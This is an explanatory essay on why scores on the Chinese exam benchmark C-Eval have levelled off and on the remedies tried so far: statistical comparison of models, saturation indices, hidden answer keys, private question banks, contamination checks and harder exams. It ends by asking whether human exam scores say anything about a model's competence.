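Suppose the two models took the validation split, where 93.3 percent is 1,256 right answers and 91.4 percent is 1,230. Good models tend to fail on the same questions, so their answers might overlap like this (the overlap is invented):

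| | Qwen3.6-27B right | Qwen3.6-27B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.6-Plus right** | 1,210 | 46 |
| **Qwen3.6-Plus wrong** | 20 | 70 |

The 1,280 questions that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which model is better. Only the other 66 matter, and Qwen3.6-Plus won those by 46 to 20. If the models were equally good, each of the 66 would be like the toss of a coin, and the difference between wins and losses would typically be about √66, or 8. The actual difference is 26, so the gap is

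(46 − 20) / √66 = 3.2 standard errors.

This is well above the threshold, although neither score has changed. If the models made mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 190 questions instead of 66, and the lead of 26 would be only 1.9 standard errors, as in the earlier calculation.

Comparing two models question by question requires their individual answers, and most developers publish only percentages. Anyone can make this comparison on C-Eval's validation split for models they can run. The test split's answer key is private, but a tester who has both models' answers can count the questions on which the models chose different letters, and only on those questions can one model be right and the other wrong. If the models chose different letters on 1,000 of the 12,342 questions, the standard error of the difference is at most √1,000 / 12,342, or 0.26 points, compared with 0.34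 by the ordinary formula.

### A measure of saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison of two scores into a measure for a whole benchmark. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but far below that score, they call it stagnated, because a better kind of model may still pull ahead.

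Their index compares the best score with the fifth-best:

1. Replace the number of questions n by an effective size, n to the power 0.5 (the square root).
2. Compute the standard error of the difference with this smaller number.
3. Divide the gap between the two scores by that standard error to get R.
4. The index is exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the top five are close together compared with the noise, and an index near 0 means they are well spread out. Akhtar and colleagues label values of 0.7 or above as high saturation and values of 0.9 or above as very high.

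The top five on C-Eval depend on the leaderboard. LLM Stats lists 17 models, with Qwen3.6-Plus first at 93.3 percent and apparently Qwen3.6-27B fifth at 91.4 percent. The effective size of the test split is √12,342, or about 111 questions, so the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points, R is 0.53 and the index is 0.75. But LLM Stats omits several models in Alibaba's table. If we add those and exclude base models, the top five scores range from 94.0 to 93.0 percent, and the index rises to 0.91.

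The choice of n matters even more:

| Best and fifth-best score | Split | Index with the square root of n | Index with the full n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.3 and 91.4 | Test | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 93.3 and 91.4 | Validation | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 94.0 and 93.0 | Test | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| 94.0 and 93.0 | Validation | 0.97 | 0.33 |

C-Eval's test split is therefore highly saturated if the standard error uses the square root of n, but not saturated at all if it uses the full n. Akhtar and colleagues took the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated. That is a practical reason, but a score on 12,342 questions still has less sampling noise than a score on 111.

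Neither the square root of n nor the full n works well on its own. With the square root, the index understates large gaps. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the best and fifth-best models are 11.4 points apart, but this is only 1.2 standard errors, which would count as a tie under the usual 1.96 rule. With the full n, the index can be low even when a test is obviously saturated. The top five models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, score between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, a difference of five problems, yet the index is only 0.14.

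Using the full n can also make a perfectly saturated benchmark look as if it could still tell models apart. Even five equally good models would get slightly different scores by chance, and the index uses the highest and lowest of the five. If these chance differences were independent, those two scores would typically be about 1.6 standard errors apart, which gives an index of about 0.08.

The square root makes more sense for scores that different companies measured in different setups, where an error of three or four points is quite possible. When one team ran all the models in one setup, the square root ignores most of the information in the test, and a question-by-question comparison is the better guide.

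### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept mainly text benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added some to cover gaps such as multilingual tests. The final 60 include C-Eval and AGIEval but not CMMLU.

Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The count depends on the square root. With the full n, every index would be lower, and only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks would keep the same one of the five labels. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation would change much less (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the study's ranking is more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

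When the researchers considered all the factors together, a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Saturation was high in 42.9 percent of benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own.

Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated. More questions reduce the standard error, so the same gap between scores gives a lower index. Suppose the top scores are 93.3 and 91.4 percent on each of two benchmarks, one with 1,346 questions and the other with 12,342. Their indices are 0.91 and 0.75, even though the models scored the same on both. The finding is still useful for designing tests, since more questions make small differences easier to see, but it doesn't show that models take longer to master a large test.

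Several features that people expect to keep a benchmark useful made no clear difference:

| Feature | Benchmarks with and without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private test data | 4 and 56 | No meaningful difference |
| Open answers instead of fixed options | 31 and 28 | No meaningful difference |
| More than one language | 16 and 44 | Less saturated, but also 16 months younger on average |

The result for open answers is more reliable because the two groups are of similar size and age. The result for private data comes from only four benchmarks. If privacy cut the risk of saturation from one half to one quarter, an average of one of the four would be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Akhtar and colleagues sensibly advise benchmark builders not to rely on privacy alone, but their data don't show that privacy is useless.

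Benchmarks written or selected by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. A benchmark's citation count made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for its age. They suspect that years of work against the same fixed questions gradually push the top scores together, but a comparison of leaderboards can't establish the cause.

### Why scores stop rising

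Scores can level off near the top because models have mastered the task, because wrong answer keys cap the score, or because the test is too small to show the differences that remain. In slides on their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) describe saturation on a faulty benchmark as the worst case, because it creates false confidence that models have acquired the ability being tested.

If models had mastered C-Eval's subjects, they should do about equally well on new questions of the same kind, and their few remaining mistakes should be slips. Models can keep learning after their C-Eval scores level off, as DeepSeek's base models show. From V3.2 to V4-Pro, the C-Eval score rose only from 90.4 to 93.1. In the same setup, the score on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, rose from 28.3 to 55.2 percent. The newer model knows many more facts, but C-Eval has few questions that could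 show this.

The CMMLU team estimates that wrong answer keys cap scores on the benchmark at about 98 percent. V4-Pro scores 90.8, so wrong keys can't explain most of its missing points. There is no comparable estimate for C-Eval. If it had the same error rate as MMLU, its ceiling would be around 93.5 percent, which is roughly where the top models score. But LLM Reference quotes a table from Tencent in which one base model scores 95.0, which suggests a higher ceiling unless the model had memorised mistakes in the key.

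Questions that don't contain enough information to settle the answer also cap the score. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. A complete arithmetic problem resolves all of it. The ceiling is lower for a question that refers to a missing diagram, and more training can't raise it. Majumdar's results with the saturation index fit this idea. The best scores on the saturated mathematics benchmarks were nearly perfect, while most writing benchmarks were saturated at scores well below the maximum. Exam questions, apart from unclear ones, should mostly behave like the mathematics.

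**Too few questions.** For two models at about 93 percent, these are the numbers of questions at which a given gap reaches 1.96 standard errors:

| True gap | Comparing total scores | Comparing question by question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,250 | 470 |
| 1 point | 5,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 points | 20,000 | 7,500 |

(The right-hand column assumes that the models differ in correctness on 4.9 percent of the questions, as in the invented example. With these numbers, a test would detect the gap about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, it would need about twice as many.)

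C-Eval's test split is large enough to show a one-point gap between models, so its size is not the main reason its top scores look alike. The validation split is too small to show a one-point gap, and a single subject can show only much larger ones. In a subject with 200 questions, two models scoring near 93 percent would have to differ by five points for us to distinguish the gap from chance.

A tester can learn a lot about why scores have plateaued from the questions that all the top models get wrong. In the invented example, the two models both miss 70 validation questions, few enough for experts to check by hand. If the models give the same answer and the experts agree with it, the key is wrong. If the key is right, the models haven't mastered the material. If different models miss different questions, and each gets its missed questions right on a second run, most of the remaining mistakes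 are slips. Only more questions or repeated runs could then separate the models.

### What a saturated test can still do

A test that can't rank the best models can still rank weaker ones. LLM Reference lists a C-Eval score of 46.4 percent for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model small enough to run on a phone, when it answers without reasoning first. The range between that score and 90 percent leaves plenty of room for differences, and gaps of several points between small models are common.

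C-Eval can also reveal a weakness in Chinese that English tests miss. Alibaba compared Qwen3.6-27B with Gemma4-31B, a Google model of similar size. Qwen and Gemma score 93.5 and 93.7 percent on MMLU-Redux, the version of MMLU that experts checked for errors, but 91.4 and 82.6 percent on C-Eval. The C-Eval gap is nearly seven standard errors even on the validation split, so it isn't luck. Gemma may know less about China, or Qwen's developers may have prepared more for this kind of exam.

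Developers can also use such a test to follow a model during training. In Meituan's experiment with two internal layouts, the models' C-Eval scores were 3.4 points apart, which is more than six standard errors on the test split and about two on the validation split. If a change in the training data takes a model's C-Eval score from 93 to 85 percent, something has probably gone wrong with its Chinese or with the way the program reads its answers. C-Eval is less useful for catching such problems at the very start of training, when a model scores about 25 percent whatever it has learned.

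The developers of the strongest models have less reason to keep running old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or MATH-500. A missing score doesn't prove that a benchmark is saturated, because a company may also leave it out to save money or to make its model look better. But missing scores make models harder to compare. The Indian models in that study have their strongest results on these two benchmarks, so a buyer has no recent scores from the leading models to measure them against.

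## Hidden answers, fresh questions and harder exams

Each of the several ways to keep an aging test useful fixes only some of its problems. Hiding the answers makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't help if the test has become too easy. A harder exam separates the best models' scores again, but it can leak as quickly as the old one.

### Hidden answers

C-Eval publishes its test questions but not the answers, which is one of the easiest protections to set up. Developers upload a model's answer letters to the website, which returns the accuracy for each subject within seconds. C-Eval accepts up to five submissions a day.

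A patient user could work out the answers from these results. The user would first upload a file that answers A to everything, then change one answer in each subject to B and upload it again. If a subject's accuracy falls, the right answer to that question is A. If it rises, the answer is B. If it stays the same, the answer is C or D, and one more upload shows which. This takes one and a half uploads per question on average. Because the website marks all 52 subjects at once, the total depends on the largest subject, college economics, which has 497 test questions. About 750 uploads would therefore reveal the entire key, which would take five months at five a day. Changing many answers at a time would be faster.

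Developers have easier ways to get the answers. Many of the test questions are probably online with their answers, as the validation questions are. For the rest, a developer can ask one of today's leading models, which get about 93 percent right. No model was that accurate in 2023, so hiding the answer key protected the test better then than it does now.

C-Eval's test answers still appear to be private. The project last updated its dataset in July 2025. An undated copy of the dataset description, apparently from partway through a change of file format, still includes instructions to submit results to get a test score.

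C-Eval's leaderboard seems dormant. The last change to the benchmark's code was in October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. In June 2026, the main text of Huang and colleagues' C-Eval home page described the data but didn't mention a leaderboard or submissions.

Hidden answers are also inconvenient, so many testers use the validation split, which includes the answers. C-Eval's documentation describes validation accuracy as a close match for test accuracy. But when tested without solved examples, nine of the eleven models in the first release scored higher on the validation split than on the test split, by up to 3.9 points (LLaMA-65B, with 38.6 percent against 34.7). Validation scores are close enough to check whether a model works, but not to rank models that are a point apart.

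It is also unclear how much hidden answers slow saturation, because Akhtar and colleagues had only four benchmarks with private test data to compare.

### Changing the questions

Another option is to change the questions between rounds, and the simplest thing to change is the numbers. In the acid-and-alkali question, suppose the mixture has a pH of 12 instead of 11. The equation becomes

0.1y − 0.01x = 0.01(x + y),

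so x : y is 9 : 2, and a model that has memorised 9 : 1 gets it wrong. But not every change works. With an acid of pH 3, an alkali of pH 12 and a mixture of pH 10, all the concentrations are a tenth of what they were. The answer is 9 : 1 again, and the question looks new but still rewards memory.

Changing the numbers in a question only helps with calculations. A question about the year a dynasty fell has the same answer however the tester words it, so a test of factual knowledge needs new questions.

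CLEVA, a Chinese benchmark from 2023, collected many new questions and drew a different subset of its data for each round of its leaderboard. Its successor, *C2LEVA* (2025), has 22 tasks in Chinese and English. It automates the renewal of its test data and adds protection to the data it releases. Automation reduces the work needed for each new round, but a program can also produce faulty questions quickly, so people still need to check a sample.

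To build MMLU-CF (2024), Microsoft reworded four-option questions from the web, shuffled the options, and replaced some of them with "None of the other choices". It published 10,000 questions and kept another 10,000 private. A model that does clearly better on the public half than on the private half has probably trained on the public questions.

GPT-4o scored 73.4 percent on the private half, compared with about 88 percent on MMLU. The gap of about 15 points may not be entirely due to leaks, because the two tests contain different questions and "None of the other choices" is harder than an ordinary distractor.

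### A new Gaokao every June

The Gaokao provides new questions every year at no cost to the tester. A model released before the exam can't have trained on that year's papers, and millions of candidates supply human scores for comparison.

In June 2024 the OpenCompass team gave the new Gaokao papers in Chinese, mathematics and English to GPT-4o and several open models. Teachers who had marked the Gaokao before graded the answers. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came first with 303 marks out of 420, but no model got more than 75 out of 150 in mathematics.

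A year later, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tested five models on a full set of exam papers from Shandong province. Experienced teachers graded the written answers without knowing which model had produced them. ByteDance's Seed1.6-Thinking came first in the humanities combination with 683 marks out of 750. In the science combination, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 655 and Seed1.6-Thinking got 648. An independent repeat would be more convincing because ByteDance organised the marking of its own model, although that model's loss to Gemini in science presumably makes rigging less likely.

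A single exam also has few questions. The 2024 mathematics paper had 19, and the last was worth 17 marks, so a seven-mark lead over the whole exam means little. The papers vary in difficulty from year to year, which makes it hard to tell how much a model has improved since the previous exam. Each paper is also fresh only for a short time, because solutions go online within hours and models trained later that year may have seen them.

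### LLMEval-Fair's bank of university questions

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, keeps its questions private and draws a new sample for every test. The team collected 78,009 questions from Chinese universities, two-thirds from postgraduate entrance exams and the rest from undergraduate finals. Two people reviewed each question. The team paid its experts $48,700 for this work, plus $10,000 for marking by hand, and spent more than $5,000 on running models.

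They then used a language model to help expand the bank to 228,604 items. One original question is about the largest possible number of nodes in a certain kind of tree diagram, with the options 39, 52, 111 and 119. The expansion turns it into four true-or-false items, one for each number. The bank therefore contains far fewer independent questions than its size suggests. Three of these four items have the answer "false", so a model that always answers "false" would be right 75 percent of the time, though it would need a good explanation for full marks.

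Zhang and colleagues checked the expansion by testing five models on both the original and the expanded questions. The average score hardly changed and the ranking stayed the same, but GPT-4o's lead over o3-mini shrank from 9.7 points on the original questions (84.6 vs. 74.9) to 0.6 on the expanded ones (81.4 vs. 80.8).

For each test, the system draws 1,000 items, about 100 from each of ten disciplines. It sends them to the model one at a time, without the answers, so that nobody can download the bank in bulk. LLMEval, the wider project, also gives later models from the same company different items. (A different item can still be a variant of the same original question.)

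GPT-4o compares each response with the reference answer and awards up to three stars:

| Stars | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | Wrong | Partly reasonable |
| 2 | Correct | Partly reasonable |
| 3 | Correct | Reasonable |

The score is the number of stars earned as a percentage of the maximum, 3,000, so a score of 90 doesn't mean 90 percent of the answers were right. A model that earned three stars on 850 items and one star on the other 150 would also score 90.

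The marking looks fairly reliable. GPT-4o's agreement with human experts averaged about 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Models from ByteDance and Google agreed with the experts much less (between 0.4 and 0.5), but all three markers ranked 13 models in a similar order. None of them favoured its own company's models by more than 0.12 stars.

### A ceiling near 90?

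Zhang and colleagues report results for 59 models over 30 months. These are some of them, with the dates that LLMEval gives for the tests:

| Model | Tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2023 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4 | September 2023 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | July 2025 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2025 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2025 | 91.2 |
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro (ByteDance) | July 2025 | 93.7 |
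| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 86.4 |

LLMEval's list dates 26 of the 59 tests to two days, 21 July and 1 August 2025, so testing was not spread evenly over the study's 30 months. Zhang and colleagues write that they usually tested a model within a week of its release, but the GPT-4o version tested then was already eight months old. Testing many models at once makes them easier to compare, but it gives a less detailed picture of progress.

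The leading models scored around 90. This doesn't show that there are fundamental limits in how current models are built, although Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign of them. Doubao had already reached 93.7, and the tests end in December 2025, before several generations of stronger models came out. Faulty reference answers or the marking could also have held scores down. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored four points lower than the older V3, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to its tendency to give the right answer in the middle of a long explanation. If so, it lost marks for how it wrote its answers as well as for getting them wrong.

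The scores also depend on which questions each model draws. To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues report a relative score, a model's score as a percentage of Doubao's. That would help if Doubao answered the same questions as each model, but the published figures divide every score by the same 93.67, Doubao's score, which can't change the ranking or make up for an easy draw.

They repeated the test with five models. Three of the relative scores, in three draws of 1,000 items, were:

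| Model | First draw | Second draw | Third draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.2 | 92.6 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 90.2 | 91.5 |

All three relative scores rose each time, and so did o3-mini's. The most likely reason is that Doubao did slightly worse each time, which would mean that its first score, on which the whole leaderboard is based, was somewhat lucky. Doubao's relative score is 100 by definition, so its variance of zero doesn't show that it is stable, although Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence.

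The five models stayed in the same order in every draw, including larger draws of 2,000 and 4,000 items. But they were roughly three to five points apart, so this was an easy test of whether the ranking was stable. On the main leaderboard, second and sixth place are less than one point apart, and another draw could easily reorder the models in that range.

### Does C-Eval rank models differently?

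If leaks had distorted C-Eval, its ranking should differ from one based on private questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two for six models:

| Model | LLMEval-Fair score | LLMEval-Fair rank | C-Eval rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 89.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.2 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 6 | 6 |

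They report a rank correlation of 0.657, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The ranks in the table give a slightly lower figure. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/210, or 0.60.

Neither figure is strong evidence, because there are only six models. The reported p-value is 0.156, which means two unrelated rankings would show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 16 percent of the time. So the comparison can't rule out that the rankings are unrelated, or that they agree closely. Doubao-1.5-Pro is only 0.7 points behind DeepSeek-V3 on LLMEval-Fair, a gap that chance could easily produce. If those two models swapped places, the correlation would rise to 0.77.

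Zhang and colleagues also looked for leaks directly. They removed part of each question and asked the models to fill it in, with three attempts at each of 1,000 questions. These are the numbers of successful completions:

| Model | C-Eval | LLMEval-Fair's bank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 136 | 80 | +56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 224 | 179 | +45 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 117 | 76 | +41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72 | 36 | +36 |
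| GPT-4o | 62 | 48 | +14 |
| o3-mini | 45 | 75 | −30 |

Five of the six models completed more C-Eval questions than private ones, as expected if they had trained on some of C-Eval. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the public benchmarks have leaked severely and that their own bank resists contamination. However, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 179 of the private questions. Either it had trained on those too, or a good model can often guess the missing part. If good models can guess, many of its 224 completions on C-Eval may also be guesses.

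The result for o3-mini is a bigger problem. The model completed 30 fewer questions on C-Eval than on the private bank, a difference of nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Leaks from C-Eval can't explain it either. The two sets of questions must differ in how easy they are to complete, at least for some models, and that could also explain part of the other differences. A fairer control would use new questions with the same subjects, length and format as C-Eval's.

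The completions don't explain the rankings either. Zhang and colleagues write that the two models C-Eval ranks too high, Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro, also have the most completions. But DeepSeek-V3 completed more C-Eval questions than Doubao, and C-Eval ranks it two places lower than LLMEval-Fair does. C-Eval has certainly leaked to some extent, but this test doesn't show how much the leak changes its ranking.

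### The private bank becomes public

Using a private question bank also exposes its contents. Zhang and colleagues tested ten OpenAI models at least three times each, which sent at least 30,000 items to OpenAI. The marker was also an OpenAI model, and its prompt contained both the question and the reference answer. A company may promise not to train on its customers' data, but the tester cannot check. It is safest to run both the tested model and the marker on the tester's own machines, which is possible only with open models.

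This matters less now for LLMEval-Fair, because Zhang and colleagues have released the whole question bank. LLMEval still calls the bank proprietary in its announcement of the paper. Anyone can now check the answers for mistakes, and testers can still draw a new sample each time. But developers can also train on all 228,604 items, so scores for models trained after the release are as suspect as scores on any public test.

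The same team's later logic benchmark, LLMEval-Logic, is 80 percent public, with the other 20 percent kept as a private test set, according to LLMEval's *Comprehensive Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Outsiders can inspect the public questions, and evaluators can use the private ones to check whether a model has merely learned the public ones. The benchmark is also harder, and the strongest of 14 models solved only 37.5 percent of its hard items.

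### Harder exams

A harder exam is the most direct answer to saturation. Three of the best known raised the difficulty in different ways:

| Exam | What changed | Best score at release | A later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (2024) | Easy MMLU questions removed, harder ones added, ten options instead of four | 72.6 percent (GPT-4o) | 84.0 (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) |
| SuperGPQA (2025) | 26,529 questions in 285 graduate fields, mostly with ten options | 61.8 percent (DeepSeek-R1) | 64.9 (Qwen3-235B, July 2025) |
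| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | New questions by specialists, most without options | Under 10 percent | 37.5 (Gemini 3 Pro without tools, November 2025) |

The later scores for two of the exams are more than a year old, and today's best models probably do better on all three.

To build MMLU-Pro, researchers had eight models answer the MMLU questions and removed 5,886 that more than four of them got right. They then added problems from other sources and more wrong answer choices. Written reasoning helps much more on the new test. It raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points, compared with one or two on MMLU. But Chandak and colleagues found that the extra choices contain clues to the right answer. MMLU-Pro also didn't stay difficult for long, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 84 percent only seven months after the test's release.

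SuperGPQA mainly adds breadth. It covers fields that most exams leave out, such as light industry and agriculture, with at least 50 questions in each. This makes it useful for finding gaps in a model's knowledge, although 50 questions can show only large differences within a field.

Humanity's Last Exam is the hardest of the three and probably the most expensive. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. A question went on to human review only if leading models had failed it, which is partly why the first scores were very low. A score of 5 percent in January 2025 therefore didn't mean that a model could answer only 5 percent of difficult academic questions.

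Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose specialists submit 100 questions, five of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 80 percent of the sound ones. The filter removes 76 sound questions and keeps 19. It also keeps all five faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5 percent to 21 percent (5 out of 24).

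Careful review can remove many of these errors, but not all. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated that about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Anyone who makes a test harder by filtering should therefore put more effort into checking the answer key than they would for an ordinary exam.

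### Which remedy for which fault

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Faults it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the answers | Direct copying of the key | Questions already online with answers, saturation, guessing | Outsiders can't check the key or compare models question by question |
| Reword the questions or change the numbers | Memorised wording and answers | Saturation; memorised facts still help | Every new version needs checking |
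| Draw from a private bank | Training on a fixed test | Faulty answers, luck of the draw, leaks to the companies tested | Collecting and guarding a large stock of questions |
| Use each year's new exam | Leaks before the test date | Few questions, uneven difficulty, a short fresh period | Teachers to mark the written answers |
| Write a harder exam | Saturation | Leaks after release, clues in the options, often more wrong keys | Specialists to write and check the questions |

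## The argument from exam scores to competence

Suppose a test had none of the faults described so far. The questions are new, the answer key is right, and the best models are still well short of full marks. A high score would show that a model is good at this exam. Readers usually want to conclude more than that, for instance that a model with a high score in law can help with a legal problem. The argument needs three premises:

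1. In people, a good score on the exam is a good sign of competence.
2. The model scores as well as competent people do.
3. A score means the same for a model as for a person.

If all three premises are true, the model is probably competent too. Published comparisons usually give figures for the second and don't state the third.

Zhong and colleagues rely on this argument to explain why AGIEval uses official exams. One of their two design principles is "relevance to real-world scenarios". They write that tasks from demanding admission and qualification exams reflect the challenges people commonly meet, and that the lawyer qualification test shows how models perform in legal expertise and ethical judgment. Such exams may measure these abilities in people, but they do so in a model only if its score means the same as a person's, and Zhong and colleagues don't argue that it does. They do warn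 that exam results don't cover everything human candidates know and can do.

### Why an exam works for people

An exam covers only a small part of its subject. *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts who set the Gaokao spend two months in isolation each year and write 490 new questions, each covering two or three concepts from a pool of more than 10,000. Even if no concept came up twice, the questions would cover at most 15 percent of the pool. But candidates don't know which concepts will come up, so those who do well probably know much of the rest. The same reasoning applies to a model, provided it hasn't seen the questions.

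A person's exam result is also evidence of skills that the exam doesn't test. Someone who knows contract law has usually spent years studying it, and has learned to read a long lease and to notice what a client has left out. Hardly any human lawyers invent court cases, so a multiple-choice exam doesn't have to check for it. Language models do invent them, and a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers who had cited cases made up by an AI system.

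That example comes from Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human traits in AI. Test designers select questions using answers from a sample of the people the test is for, then check in the same population that the scores measure what they are meant to. Nobody has done this for models. Sühr and colleagues compare giving models these tests to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

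Developers can also train a model on exam material without the years of study that normally accompany it. Lei and colleagues did this with a 20-billion-parameter model, which then scored 84.9 percent on GAOKAO-Bench. The model also improved on C-Eval, CMMLU, MMLU and a mathematics test, so the training helped on more than one exam, but these tests are all of much the same kind.

### Two kinds of validity in a lawyers' exam

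Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is how well its scores forecast performance on something outside the test. Both depend on what someone wants to conclude from the score. A driving theory test may be a valid test of whether people know the road signs but a poor test of whether they can park. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* likewise argues that an exam score means nothing until someone draws an inference from it.

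An American bar exam is supposed to measure the minimum competence a lawyer needs. Its construct validity depends on whether the questions cover the work and whether anything else, such as reading speed, affects the marks. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out that the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share, tests general law and not the law of any one state. A candidate can therefore pass without knowing the local rules that clients will ask about.

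A Nevada study tested how well bar exam scores predict lawyers' later work. It compared the scores of about 520 lawyers with one to five years of experience with ratings from supervisors, colleagues and judges. Two people involved in the study, David Faigman and Richard Trachok, reported in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023) that multiple-choice scores had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. Scores on the written parts were little better as predictors, though they correlated modestly with the judges' ratings.

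But all of these lawyers had passed the exam, so the study can't show how those who failed would have done, and leaving out the weakest candidates tends to lower a correlation. Research on misconduct is also mixed. In California, lawyers with lower bar scores faced more professional discipline, according to a 2019 paper by Anderson and Muller listed on the blog Excess of Democracy. But *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021) found that lawyers licensed without a bar exam received public sanctions at similar rates to other lawyers for the first ten years of their careers. So even for people, a high bar score is only a weak sign of good lawyering, at least among those who pass.

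### Are hard questions hard for models?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed the premise that exam scores mean the same for models as for people in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, written soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. They argued that a model that has never seen a question has almost certainly seen similar ones, so it can get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs. Bar exam questions resemble one another more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so this familiarity helps more with the exam than with the job. They also argued that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, which models are best at, and too little to practical skills.

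The first objection is weaker than it was, because newer models are much better at working through problems they haven't seen. Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4, by contrast, regularly solved easy programming-contest problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September, about when its training data ended. Human candidates also practise on past papers, so the difference between them and models was always one of degree. The objection about practical skills still stands, because it concerns skills that exams don't test.

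A more direct check is to ask whether models find the same questions hard as people do. Exam designers often use the Rasch model, in which the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the candidate's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the candidate has an even chance. A candidate two units above the question's difficulty gets it right 88 percent of the time, and one two units below gets it right 12 percent of the time. One number can describe a candidate because the questions have the same difficulties for everyone.

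The general requirement, which psychometricians call measurement invariance, is that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. Models may be better or worse than people overall, but the questions should rank in the same order of difficulty for both. If they don't, a person and a model can both score 70 percent by getting different questions right, and we can't infer much about the model from what we know about people with that score.

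Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this with 21 models and four exams with difficulty figures from real candidates. They treated the models as a class of pupils and worked out which questions were hard for the models. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

| Exam | Rank correlation between human and model difficulty | Hardest third for people: share solved by over 90% of models | Other two-thirds: share solved by over 90% of models |
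|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 78% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 56% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% | 42% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% | 66% |

Two large groups of human candidates would normally agree much more closely than this. In medicine, a right answer to one of the hardest questions suggests a strong human candidate, but nearly all the models answered most of them. The correlation in medicine is low partly because the exam was so easy for the models that its questions differed little in difficulty for them. The sample is also small, with only 21 models, several of them closely related. The opposite mismatch was rare. On every exam, most of the models failed at most 1.3 percent of the questions that people found easy.

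Lei and colleagues report an even looser link on the Gaokao papers of June 2024. They tested only models released before the exam, and the Rasch curve fitted the models' marks worse than a flat line (an R² of −0.23). But they used difficulty ratings from experts and language models rather than pupils' results, and compared the models with a theoretical human curve. Some of the misfit may therefore come from the ratings. *RIDE* (2025) reports a moderate link for mathematics problems, with a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and models' accuracy. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but the extent varies widely between subjects and tests.

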